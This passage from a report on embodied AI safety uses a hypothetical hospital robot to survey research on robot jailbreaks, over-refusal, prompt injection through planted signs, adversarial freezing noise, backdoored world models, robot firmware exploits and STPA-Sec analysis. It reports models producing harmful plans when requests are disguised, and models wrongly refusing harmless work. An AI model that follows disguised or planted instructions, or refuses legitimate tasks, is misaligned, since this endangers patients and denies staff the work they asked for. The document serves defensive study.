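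Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) compared open and disguised requests on a larger scale in *AGENTSAFE*. They wrote 1,350 hazardous instructions for a simulated household robot, each a threat to people, the surroundings or the robot itself. They then disguised the instructions in six ways, including ciphers, other languages and fictional stories. For each model, they recorded how often it refused and how often it produced a complete plan. The figures here are averages over the three kinds of target.

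| Model | Refused, open request | Refused, disguised | Complete plan, open request | Complete plan, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 50% | 30% | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18% | 38% | 76% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 60% | 52% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 28% | 68% | 31% |
| Grok-2 Vision | 24% | 28% | 71% | 42% |

In Liu and colleagues' averages, only GLM refused less often when the request was disguised, although they write that the disguises significantly reduced refusals. The other four models refused more often, and all five produced fewer complete plans. Some of the disguises probably made the request harder for the models to interpret or made it look suspicious.

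But an attacker would use the most effective disguise, not an average one. For instructions to harm people, Grok produced a complete plan for 38% of open requests, 17% of disguised requests on average, and 54% of requests with the most effective disguise. For GPT-4o, the figures were 14%, 4% and 19%. With the other three models, even the most effective disguise produced a complete plan less often than an open request.

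On average, the models refused 63% of open requests to harm a person, but only 14% of those to damage the robot and 10% of those to damage the surroundings. These priorities are questionable in a hospital, where someone could slip on a flooded floor and break a hip.

Counting only the harmful plans that a robot completes would be misleading too. GLM completed almost none, but it also completed only 4.7% of the harmless tasks, so the low figure mostly reflects incompetence. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a similar finding by Lu and colleagues, that many jailbreaks produce plans that look harmful but fail because they call functions that don't exist or require movements that the robot can't make. This accidental protection will disappear as robots become more capable.

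The models in *AGENTSAFE* are now old, but jailbreaks still work on some newer ones. RoboJailBench, a benchmark by Yeke and colleagues, pairs malicious and harmless goals in the same scene. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports the benchmark's results for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model that reasons and plans for robots. The RoboPAIR attack succeeded in 81% of cases, and RoboGuard, which checks the robot's plan against safety rules, reduced this to 31%. But an attack that described a harmful act in innocent terms still succeeded in 94% of cases with RoboGuard running. A manufacturer that had tested RoboGuard only against RoboPAIR would have greatly overestimated how well it protects the robot.

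Google DeepMind released a benchmark called ASIMOV-Jailbreak in November 2026 and reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance for its own model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). If that meant each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a visitor would have an even chance of succeeding within 139 attempts, and sooner if he learned from his failures. If the robot called a member of staff after five refusals, his chance would be about 2.5%. The hospital can set such a limit without improving the model, but it would not stop a nurse's mistaken instruction, which the robot carries out the first time.

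### Text planted in the surroundings

In *CHAI: Command Hijacking against Embodied AI* (2025), Luis Burbano and colleagues planted misleading signs in view of drones and cars that rely on vision-language models. They used an automated search to find effective wording and appearance for the signs. They report success rates of up to 95.5% against a drone that tracks objects, 81.8% against a driving system and 68.1% against a drone that chooses where to land. They also deceived a small real vehicle. The signs work largely through the meaning of their words, whereas an adversarial patch can use a pattern that means nothing to a person.

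Ma and colleagues attribute prompt injection to the lack of strict isolation between a system's own instructions, including its safety rules, and text from users or the environment. A language model receives all of this as one input and has to identify which parts are instructions to follow. Training can improve this, but the notice by bed 3 may look exactly like one from hospital management.

The robot can't ignore text, because it has to read door numbers, medicine labels and wet-floor signs. One possible rule is that text in the surroundings may make the robot more careful but may never make it less careful or change its destination. A wet-floor sign would slow the robot down, and a notice with new orders would have no effect. Anyone could still stop deliveries to a ward by putting up a false "no entry" sign, but delaying a pot of tea is less harmful than scalding someone.

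A separate check can enforce part of this rule. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites work by Samarakoon and colleagues (2026), in which a second call to a vision-language model compares the robot's plan with the user's original command. This substantially reduced attacks by text in the scene. If the nurse said bed 4 and the plan leads to bed 3, the check should catch the difference. But when the nurse overlooks a danger, or a visitor asks for harm, the plan matches the command, so the check finds nothing wrong. It may also fail if the same notice misleads the second model.

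### What a combined safety score hides

Suppose robot A refuses 95% of hostile requests but notices only 20% of ordinary dangers, and robot B has these rates reversed. A benchmark that averages the two rates gives both robots 57.5%. Suppose also that among 10,000 instructions on a ward, 50 involve a danger that the user overlooked and one is hostile. Robot A carries out about 40 dangerous instructions, nearly all of them mistakes, while robot B carries out about three. The hospital should clearly prefer B, at least until a hostile visitor learns that it obeys 80% of hostile requests.

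Sun and colleagues tested the same models on both kinds of danger, using the doll and the ordinary-sounding tasks. When the models controlled a real robot's grippers, four of the six refused to stab the doll in 70 of 78 trials. All six models together refused the burner and power-bank tasks in only 8 of 254 trials and never refused the toaster task. Testing with the doll alone would have made the first four models look very cautious. The other two, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused nothing in their 201 trials, although GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every request in text.

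Even the refusals over the doll are hard to interpret. Of the 69 refusals that came before the robot moved, 35 were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. Those models behaved sensibly, since a robot that can't tell a doll from a baby shouldn't use its knife. But better vision could make them refuse less often, even if they judged harm the same way.

Developers sometimes make this distinction. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) treats respectful dialogue, common-sense physical safety and automated searches for weaknesses as separate parts of its safety work. Buyers should also ask for separate results for each, and for planted text.

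### The cost of refusing

How often a robot refuses harmful instructions means little without knowing how it handles harmless ones, because a robot that refuses everything also refuses a hostile visitor. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) measured both on 72 language models that planned for a simulated hospital robot. They used 270 harmful instructions, such as giving one patient another's medication, and rewrote each as a harmless instruction of similar length and structure. Another language model judged the answers.

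On average, the 72 models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of the harmful cases and wrongly refused 11.9% of the harmless ones. They had more trouble with plausible requests, such as changing the settings on a medical device, than with openly destructive ones. A model's rate of violations was almost unrelated to its rate of wrong refusals, which means many models could become safer without refusing more harmless work.

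The seven Claude models tested had the lowest violation rate, 13.5% on average, but those with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly refused 33.5% of them. The seven Gemini models showed the same pattern. Seven models is a small sample, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, so the trade-off might be milder in practice. The harmless instructions are also counterparts of harmful ones and resemble them more closely than most work on a ward does. In *AGENTSAFE*, where the harmless tasks were things like putting an apple in the fridge, no model refused any.

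A crude safeguard can make a model refuse harmless instructions without reliably preventing violations on harmful ones. Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to behave responsibly to the instructions of the 17 least safe models, and the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7%, but still committed violations in at least 71.9% of the harmful cases.

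More careful designs have better reported results. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested its own method on a benchmark of 70 cases. No attack succeeded, and the robot completed all the permitted work. In the same test, RoboGuard let 10% of attacks through and completed 73% of the work. The new method also carried out all 40 of the safe instructions it was given. By the rule of three, its true rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as about 7%, which would frustrate staff on a busy ward.

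A model that outputs movements instead of words needs some skill to refuse an instruction. *HazardArena* generates training examples of refusal in which the robot starts on a harmless part of the task, approaches the work area and then returns to a safe resting position.

The robot can also ask. *CATWAY* (2026) treats acting, asking and refusing as three separate choices, and cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tries something to one that refuses. It notes that earlier robot systems of this kind did not link their thresholds for asking to how bad an error would be. If the answer is reliable, the robot should ask when pL is greater than c, where p is the probability of an accident, L is the harm it would do and c is the harm done by interrupting the nurse. If a scald is 10,000 times as bad as an interruption, the robot should ask whenever the risk of a scald is above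 1 in 10,000. Google DeepMind (2026) has introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which includes tests of how a robot's model resolves uncertainty.

A robot can catch a mistaken or planted instruction by checking with a well-meaning user, but checking with a malicious one doesn't help. If a nurse gives an instruction without noticing that a patient is getting up, the robot can tell her, and she will probably ask it to wait. If the robot reads a planted notice, it can ask her whether to follow it, and she can say no. A hostile visitor will tell the robot to go ahead, so it has to refuse him or ask someone else.

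## Safeguards against accidents when someone attacks them

A robot that can refuse and ask questions will still make mistakes, so its makers add safeguards that don't depend on the learned model's judgement. The hospital robot already has a speed limiter and an emergency stop button. Suppose it also has a force limit on its arm, an automatic stop for when its sensor readings conflict, a monitor that keeps it at a safe distance from people, and a second learned model that predicts whether a movement will hurt anyone. Each of these safeguards against accidents relies on an assumption, and an attacker who can make that assumption false may defeat the safeguard without tampering with it.

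### Limits on speed and force

The speed limiter relies on the limit staying the same when the model fails. A VLA error might produce a command to move at three metres per second, but it won't also change the setting that caps the robot's speed at one.

The speed limit affects both how much energy a moving robot carries and how far it travels before it stops. Its kinetic energy is ½mv², so a 60-kilogram robot carries 30 joules at one metre per second and 270 at three. If it starts to brake after 0.2 seconds and then slows by one metre per second every second, it needs 0.7 metres to stop at the lower speed and 5.1 metres at the higher one. An automatic stop that reacts to anyone within a metre is therefore adequate only while the speed limit holds, so an intruder who removes the limit defeats both safeguards.

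An intruder who controls the robot's computer can change a speed limit set in software. If the manufacturer instead fits motors and gears that can't drive the wheels faster than 1.2 metres per second, no command can make the robot go faster on a level floor. However, the robot then can't hurry when a patient urgently needs blood, and even at the permitted speed it can still run into someone while carrying hot tea.

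A force limit relies on an assumption about what the robot is holding. Suppose the arm can push with at most 100 newtons. Spread over 10 square centimetres of padded gripper, that force produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. At the tip of a pair of scissors, with an area of one square millimetre, the pressure is 1,000 times as high. If an attacker gets the robot to pick up scissors, the force limit still works but gives little protection. The maker could shape the gripper so that it can't hold a thin blade, but then the robot couldn't fetch scissors for a nurse.

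### Limits that an intruder can rewrite

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, a report on the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), he had found two ways to take full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. One starts from the robot's own network, and the other works from anywhere within Bluetooth range. The Bluetooth route relied on Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any customer with an account without checking who owned the robot.

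Public vulnerability records rate both flaws as high severity. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, gives the network flaw 8.7 out of 10, and VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives the Bluetooth flaw 7.7. Both records cover the G1 EDU with firmware up to version 1.5.2. Laflamme's title, reproduced in Laskov's *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (2026), refers to "Any Unitree G1", but The Hacker News notes that Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed the flaws in other models. Laflamme reproduced them on four robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

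The most important safety point in Laflamme's report, quoted by Paganini (2026) in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, is that an intruder could disable collision detection and other safety checks on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds. This is plausible for someone with full control of the computer that runs the motors, but Laflamme presents it as a possibility, not as something he did. The press accounts report no injuries or criminal use. Laflamme also showed that one hijacked robot could attack another, but he tested this on only two robots in the same room, so it is unknown how far such an attack would spread through a building.

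Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published. After that, the Bluetooth route required either an account linked to the target robot or a key the attacker already had. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) said in December that firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme hasn't checked this.

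Other weaknesses could also let an intruder change a software limit. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes how two other researchers had already found a way to take over several Unitree models through their Bluetooth set-up. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, warns that outsiders could alter Unitree's firmware updates and that the robots would accept the altered versions as genuine. An attacker could then change a speed limit through what looks like an official update.

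Security flaws like Unitree's aren't unusual. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes tests of a robot lawnmower, a window-cleaning robot and a wearable powered exoskeleton. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands from strangers up to 70 metres away. Starting from one lawnmower, the testers gained the ability to command 267 others. IOActive sells security testing, so it benefits from alarming findings, but these are specific and serious.

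### Triton and the separate safety controller

A safety limit that runs on the same computer as the model protects against the model's mistakes, but not against someone who takes over the computer. Industry's usual remedy is a separate safety controller, a small computer that only enforces limits and shuts the machine down. But in 2017, attackers broke into such controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

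The Triton malware targeted Triconex controllers, which Schneider Electric makes for refineries and similar plants. Each controller has three processors that run the same program and compare results. When the attackers tried to reprogram several controllers in August 2017, a check between the processors failed and the controllers shut down part of the plant. An earlier shutdown, in June, was apparently mistaken for an ordinary fault. As far as is publicly known, neither shutdown injured anyone.

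FireEye, a security firm that investigated the attack, concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers had accidentally caused the August shutdown while developing a way to do physical damage. They already had access to systems that could have stopped the plant more simply. Investigators found no finished program for causing damage, so the attackers' intent to do damage is an inference. In 2022 the US government unsealed an indictment accusing an employee of a Russian research institute of taking part.

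Triconex controllers have a physical key switch that can block remote programming. Schneider Electric said that someone had left the switch in the position that allows remote programming. Such a hardware safeguard protects well against intruders, but only if someone turns the key back after maintenance.

Triton didn't involve a learned model, but a hospital robot with a separate safety controller could have the same weakness. Disabling a safeguard causes no harm until something else goes wrong. Suppose the robot's VLA outputs an unsafe speed command ten times a year. If the controller's speed limiter fails to block one such command in 1,000, the robot exceeds the safe speed about once a century. If an intruder disables the limiter unnoticed, the robot does so at the VLA's next unsafe command, after about five weeks on average.

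Regular tests can reduce this risk. If staff test the limiter every 30 days and it breaks on a random day, the robot has about a 32% chance of speeding before the next test. An intruder who knows the schedule can disable the limiter just after a test, which raises the chance to 56%. With a test every morning, the chance is below 3% in both cases. Staff need to measure the robot's actual speed, because an intruder may be able to make the controller falsely report that the limiter works. Tests also do little to stop an intruder who can send the unsafe command directly.

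### The emergency stop

The emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time, and if the button cuts power to the motors whatever the software is doing. A network intruder can't prevent the power cut if the button physically breaks the circuit, but can choose a moment when nobody is close. If a nurse takes two seconds to reach the button, a robot moving at one metre per second travels two metres in that time.

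A stop command sent by radio gives an attacker more options. The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. An attacker could therefore stop the robot when its operator needed it to move, or keep the operator from stopping it. INCIBE's July advisory recorded no known exploitation and no fix.

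Cutting the power isn't safe for every robot. A humanoid uses its motors to balance, so a G1 that suddenly loses power could fall on the person who pressed the emergency stop button. It would be safer for the robot to crouch before the power goes off, but software would then control the shutdown, and an intruder may be able to change that software.

### Monitors that keep a safe distance

A runtime monitor checks the robot's commands while it works and overrules those that would lead to danger. Some monitors come with a mathematical proof. A *control barrier function*, in the form that Aaron Ames and colleagues developed in the 2010s, gives every state of the robot a value h, which is zero or more when the state is safe. The monitor allows only commands that satisfy

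dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach. Since h can't shrink faster than an exponential decay, it never falls below zero if it starts above it.

For the hospital robot, let d be the distance in metres to a patient who is standing still, and let h = d − 0.5, so that the robot has to stay half a metre away. If the robot drives straight at the patient with speed v, then h shrinks at rate v and the rule becomes

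v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

With α = 1 per second, the robot may travel at one metre per second when it is 1.5 metres away and at half that speed when it is one metre away, and it has to stop at half a metre.

The proof covers every command the VLA could give. Engineers can therefore use this method unchanged whether the VLA requests too much speed by mistake, after a jailbreak or because of a planted notice.

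However, the proof assumes that the robot measures d correctly. If the patient is 10 centimetres closer than the lidar reports, the robot stops 40 centimetres away. Engineers can allow for ordinary sensor error by adding a margin, perhaps 5 centimetres. But a laser that erases the patient from the lidar's data creates an error of several metres, and the monitor permits full speed. A margin large enough for that attack would prevent the robot from using a corridor. The makers can add a bumper that cuts the motors on contact. The laser can't affect the bumper, but the patient would still feel the bump.

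The proof also requires that there is always a permitted command. If two people walk towards the robot from opposite ends of a narrow corridor, it may have nowhere to go. The designers have to choose what the robot does then, and they usually make it stop.

### A learned model as a safety checker

Engineers can write a formula for distance, but not for every way a robot could scald a patient, so they also use learned models to check for danger. A *world model* predicts how a scene will change if the robot takes a certain action, and a checker blocks the action if the predicted result looks dangerous.

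The checker helps against accidents if it and the VLA tend to make different mistakes. But, as with redundant sensors, an attacker may defeat both at once, in this case by altering the camera images they both use. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, use the term "predictive safety illusion" for a wrong but confident prediction that makes an unsafe action appear certified.

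Their survey also describes slower attacks, in which doctored training examples teach the world model to treat a dangerous movement as harmless whenever a certain object is in view. Once the object triggers the error, the robot may store the result as legitimate experience and learn from it. If developers also use the world model to generate training examples for other robots, the error can spread to robots the attacker never reached.

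A checker can also approve a series of steps that are each harmless but dangerous together. Putting a teapot near the edge of a table is safe, and so is wiping an empty table, but wiping the table with the teapot on it could spill hot tea on a patient. A visitor could exploit this by asking for the two steps separately.

A learned checker is still useful if it can only slow or stop the robot, because the other limits apply even when an attacker fools the checker. If its approval allowed the robot to exceed the speed limit or come closer than half a metre, an attacker who fooled it would defeat those limits too.

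### When stopping is the attack

Most of these safeguards end by stopping the robot. An automatic stop helps only if the problem shows up in the robot's measurements and standing still is safe. An attacker who wants the robot to stop can trigger the safeguard deliberately, for example by shining a laser at one sensor so that its readings disagree with the others. The attacker may also be able to make the model itself stop acting.

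Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, froze vision-language-action models (VLAs) by adding faint noise to the camera image, changing pixel values by at most 4 on a 0–255 scale. VLAs have an output that ends a sequence of actions or means "do nothing", and the noise makes the model produce it. The attacker knows the model but not the user's instruction, so the noise has to work for many instructions. The researchers started with 20 sample instructions and swapped in synonyms to find the wordings that made the model hardest to freeze. They then adjusted the noise to work against those wordings and repeated both steps.

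| Model | Frozen by random noise | Frozen by noise crafted for one instruction | Frozen by FreezeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0% | 20.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0% | 2.5% | 59.8% |

These models almost never freeze by chance, so ordinary testing would rarely reveal the weakness. A freezing attack also keeps working, because a camera on the frozen arm keeps the same view. If an attack instead makes the arm move wrongly, the camera moves too, and the noise may no longer fit the new view.

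Wang and colleagues ran their tests in simulation and assumed an attacker who knows the model fully and can alter the images it receives, which a hospital visitor can't do. But the patch in *Hidden in Plain Sight* froze a robot arm while the patch was in view, which suggests that an attacker might need only a printed sheet.

A frozen robot can look like one that has finished its task or is on standby, so staff may not notice the problem for some time. A timer would help by alerting a nurse when a robot with an unfinished delivery hasn't moved for 30 seconds, but it would also raise false alarms when the robot waits that long for a lift.

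Attackers could also demand money to let robots move again. In 2018, IOActive's researchers infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots with demonstration ransomware that disrupted their work and disabled the factory reset. A hospital that relies on robots for its medicines might well pay a ransom.

Stopping a robot can be dangerous, depending on where it is and what it is doing. A robot that stops in a doorway can block a team rushing to a cardiac arrest. If a hospital robot stops while carrying blood for an operation, the delay alone could do harm. An arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a bed rail keeps pressing. A window-cleaning robot may fall if its suction stops, and IOActive's testers found that an outsider could switch the suction off while the robot was working.

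Moving to a supposedly safer place can be more dangerous than staying still. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. It should have stayed where it was, but a car that stops on a railway crossing should move. Designers can therefore give a robot several safe states, such as opening its gripper when it meets resistance or clearing a doorway before it halts. The robot then has to recognise which one applies, and an attacker can try to trigger the wrong one.

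The harm from a needless stop also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a visitor can stop the robot with a one-second laser flash. If a technician needs 15 minutes to reset it each time, 20 flashes stop the robot for five hours. If it restarts automatically once its sensors have agreed for 30 seconds, they stop it for about ten minutes. But automatic restarts are dangerous too. IOActive cites the death of a woman at an Alabama factory when an industrial robot restarted. A common compromise is to let a robot resume automatically after it stops for an obstacle, but to require a manual reset after someone presses the emergency button.

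### When safety and security requirements conflict

Anyone who sees a hospital robot pinning a patient must be able to stop it, including a visitor who has never used one. The stop button on the robot should therefore need no password, since a person has to be next to the robot to press it and it stops only that robot. But if anyone could send a stop command over the network, a stranger could halt every robot in the hospital. The remote stop should accept commands only from devices that staff have paired in advance, so that nobody has to log in during an emergency.

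An attacker might also block the remote stop. To guard against this, a control station can send the robot an authenticated signal at regular intervals, and the robot stops if valid signals stop arriving. Suppose the station sends ten signals a second and 1% are lost at random. If the robot stops after three missed signals in a row, it reacts in about 0.3 seconds but makes nearly one needless stop a day. If it waits for five, it reacts in about 0.5 seconds and makes a needless stop about once in 32 years. Real Wi-Fi tends to lose signals in bursts, so needless stops will be more common. Jamming can no longer keep the robots moving, but anyone with a radio jammer can stop them.

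Security patches create another conflict. Delaying a patch gives attackers more time to exploit a known flaw, but changing software that affects movement can introduce a new danger, so safety engineers want to retest the robot first. Suppose an unpatched robot has a 1% chance per month of an attack that injures someone, and an untested patch has a 0.2% chance of causing an equally bad injury. Even if the tests would catch every fault in the patch, they are worth waiting for only if they take less than six days. Nobody can estimate the 1% with much confidence, and it could rise sharply once someone publishes the flaw.

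Manufacturers can avoid much of this conflict by designing the robot so that most patches don't touch its safety functions. Unitree's ownership check changed only its cloud service. SharkNinja also repaired its cloud service after a researcher found that a certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to command others, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Owners had nothing to install, and the software that moves the vacuums stayed the same. For flaws in the robot itself, the manufacturer can keep the limits and stops on a separate controller. Once it has shown that the network software can't alter that controller, it can patch the network software immediately. Updates also need a digital signature that the robot checks, or attackers can use them to install their own software. IOActive's testers found that the window cleaner installed firmware without checking for one.

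This design requires a second computer and careful proof that the two are separate. Fixes for flaws in the safety controller or the VLA still need slow testing, and meanwhile the hospital may have to take its robots off the network and have nurses carry the medicines. Some flaws may never get a patch, whatever deadlines the law sets. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a new public database had confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of 255 robot-specific flaws.

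Door locks pose an older version of the problem. The hospital robot collects drugs from a locked store, and anyone inside has to be able to get out in a fire. An electromagnetic lock opens when the power fails, so a thief can get in by cutting the power. A lock that stays shut without power keeps the thief out but could trap a pharmacist. The usual solution is to lock the door only from the outside and fit a mechanical handle on the inside that always works. Firefighters then need a key to get in, and a thief who has slipped in behind the robot can still walk out.

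This doesn't suit a maternity ward, where staff also have to stop people from leaving with someone else's baby. Some American buildings use exit doors that sound an alarm when someone pushes them and open after 15 seconds, or immediately if the fire alarm goes off. The delay gives staff time to respond, but a kidnapper can avoid it by setting off the fire alarm.

The robot's medicine drawer is a simpler case, because nobody can be trapped inside it. It should stay locked when the power fails, although a nurse who needs a drug then will have to find the key.

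## Arguments for one framework and for two

A manufacturer that wants to catch conflicts like the one over the stop button can have one team analyse every cause of harm, or have separate safety and security teams compare their results. Young and Leveson made the best-known argument for a single analysis in *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013). The paper presented STPA-Sec, an extension of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the safety method Leveson had devised at MIT. They defended the idea behind it more fully in 2014.

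### Starting from the loss

Their argument has three premises:

1. The loss is the same whatever anyone intended. A nuclear power station has to produce electricity without releasing radioactivity, and a release does the same damage whether a valve stuck or a saboteur opened it.
2. Investigators may never find out what the person behind a loss intended.
3. Designers can do more about a system's vulnerabilities than about the people who might attack it. There are also probably far fewer vulnerabilities than threats, and fixing one can block many attacks, including some that nobody has thought of.

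They conclude that a team should start from the losses it can't accept, work down to the ways the system could cause them, and consider attackers near the end. They borrow the military distinction between strategy and tactics, classing the protection of a network against intruders as tactics and the continued running of the services that depend on it as strategy. They want security specialists to keep using tactics but not to start with them. One reason they give is that a defence against the most sophisticated attackers may not stop a crude one who exploits a badly written operating procedure.

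STPA suits this approach because it treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. Any controller, whether a person or a program, acts on an internal model of what it controls, and may give a dangerous command when that model is wrong. In a friendly fire incident, for example, a crew may shoot down a friendly aircraft because they mistake it for an enemy, whether the mistake came from information that failed to arrive or from deliberate deception.

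### One command through STPA-Sec

For the hospital robot's brake command, the team first lists the possible losses, such as an injury or a medicine that arrives too late. It then lists the hazards that could lead to them, such as the robot moving towards someone it can no longer avoid, or standing where it blocks a corridor or delays an urgent delivery.

Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and the feedback they receive. A nurse gives the VLA a destination. The VLA sends speed and brake commands to a motor controller, which drives the wheels, and the sensors report back to the VLA. Higher up, hospital managers decide where robots may go, and the manufacturer sends updates and receives fault reports. Because the diagram includes people and organisations as well as machines, the team can also find causes such as a manager who never passes on a warning.

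The team then considers how each command could be unsafe. STPA has four standard types:

| Type of unsafe command | Example for "brake" |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The robot doesn't brake when a patient steps out of a doorway |
| Given when it does harm | The robot brakes in a doorway as a cardiac-arrest team arrives |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The robot brakes half a second late and hits the patient |
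| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The robot releases its brake on a ramp with someone standing below |

Each type leads to requirements. For example, the robot must brake whenever a person comes within its stopping distance.

Up to this point, nobody has had to say whether a fault or an attacker is to blame. Accidental and deliberate causes part only at the last step, when the team looks for causal scenarios, the ways in which an unsafe command could come about. If the robot doesn't brake for a patient, the scenarios might include these:

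| Part of the control loop | Accidental scenario | Deliberate scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the sensors | The lidar's mount has slipped, so its beams pass over the patient's head | An intruder replays a minute of old lidar data from an empty corridor |
| The VLA's picture of the ward | It takes a patient in an unfamiliar wheelchair for furniture | Someone has doctored the training data so that it ignores a certain wheelchair |
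| The path to the motor controller | A video upload clogs the robot's internal network and delays the command | Someone floods the network on purpose |
| Another source of commands | A remote operator sends "drive on" just after the VLA brakes | An intruder forges the operator's command |

The original STPA-Sec gave analysts little help with attack scenarios. It used the same control-loop diagram as STPA and didn't mark which causes matter for security, according to *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security* (Liew, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2021). Schmittner and colleagues later added prompts to STPA-Sec for causes such as replayed commands, tampered feedback and deliberate congestion. A safety engineer who has never had to think like an intruder would probably need these prompts, though an experienced security analyst might not.

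The work also grows quickly with the number of variables. Suppose the right moment to brake depends on five variables, such as speed, slope and load, each with three possible values. That makes 243 situations, and checking each for the four types of unsafe command takes 972 questions. A sixth variable with three values raises this to 2,916. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists this reliance on combinations of variables as the method's main difficulty.

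### Does the cause really not matter?

The patient's broken hip is the same injury whether an accident or an attack caused it. SAFE, a method that Procter and colleagues developed from STPA, takes this idea further by leaving out the causes of wrong inputs. A corrupted message affects a motor controller in the same way whether it was corrupted by a frayed cable or an intruder. SAFE's users start with the component nearest the physical process and work backwards, examining seven kinds of wrong input to each component as well as the component's own faults.

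Liew and colleagues object that engineers need to know the causes to choose a sensible remedy. If nobody could realistically inject messages into a cable, it may be cheaper to fit a more reliable cable than to make an old component filter out forged messages.

Ignoring causes can also leave a system with too little protection. A common defence against corrupted messages is a checksum, a short number that the sender calculates from the message and the receiver recalculates. A 32-bit checksum misses a randomly garbled message about once in 4.3 billion times, but it misses a forged message every time, because the intruder calculates the right checksum for it. An authentication code, which the sender calculates with a secret key, stops both kinds of message, but the team will choose it only if somebody has thought of the intruder.

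Starting from losses also requires a complete list of them. A safety engineer may not think to include a stranger watching the robot's video of patients. The team can easily add this leak to the list, but it involves no unsafe movement and often no command, so its causes are hard to find in a diagram of commands.

The premise about intent is more convincing. At the Saudi plant attacked with the Triton malware, the first shutdown was apparently mistaken for an ordinary fault. If analysts had to establish intent before they could start, they would often get stuck. But after an incident, the hospital still has to ask whether someone caused it deliberately, because a fault and an attack need different repairs.

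### Where the threat model comes back

Designers also have more control over vulnerabilities than over threats. The robot's manufacturer can't choose who visits the ward, but it can stop the robot from installing unsigned updates. It still has to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, though, and it can't do that from the losses alone.

Suppose the last step of STPA-Sec reveals three weaknesses that could stop the robot from braking. The motor controller accepts any message sent over its cable, the manufacturer's remote-support login has the same password on every robot, and a laser can blind the lidar. All three can lead to the same injury, a broken hip. To rank them, the team has to consider who could exploit each one. Only someone who can open the casing can reach the cable, but a visitor could bring a laser, and the password could let a stranger abroad take over every robot the company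 has sold. If the robot charges overnight in a public corridor, the cable also becomes more urgent, because someone could have hours alone with it.

The team therefore needs a threat model again at the last step, as Young and Leveson intended, but in some cases it needs one earlier. If the control structure lists a nurse as a legitimate source of commands, the team assumes in every later step that the robot should obey her. A hospital worried about staff stealing drugs may want a second person to approve certain deliveries. That adds a controller above the nurse, so the team has to redraw the control structure and repeat much of the analysis. STPA allows for this repetition, but the team would have saved time by asking about dishonest staff at the start.

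Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) found further reasons not to leave security until last. They compared several ways of modelling threats and concluded that data flow diagrams work best with STPA-Sec, ahead of attack trees and misuse cases. These diagrams show where a message enters a system and which components handle it, so they help analysts find an intruder's way in, which a diagram of commands may not show. The results also appear to favour doing the security analysis before the safety analysis.

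It's an open question whether STPA-Sec finds more than a good red team, a group of specialists who attack a system to test it. In 2014 STPA-Sec's inventors expected a formal comparison with red teams to be complete by that spring, but it's unclear whether anyone published the results. Carnegie Mellon University's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a set of slides, suggests combining the two. A traditional red team looks for ways round the security controls, but one that used systems theory would design attacks to cause the most harmful behaviour. For the hospital robot, that could mean giving the red team the table of unsafe brake commands and asking it to cause each one. The red team would then spend less time on break-ins that can't hurt anyone, though it should also have some time to explore without the table, in case it's incomplete.

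### One definition of safety

Feng and colleagues want to unify the goal as well as the analysis. They define safety in embodied AI as a system's ability to remain "controllable, interpretable, recoverable, and aligned" when it faces random faults, attacks, unusual surroundings and errors in the model's design together. They argue that separate assessments can miss risks that arise when software, sensors and motors interact.

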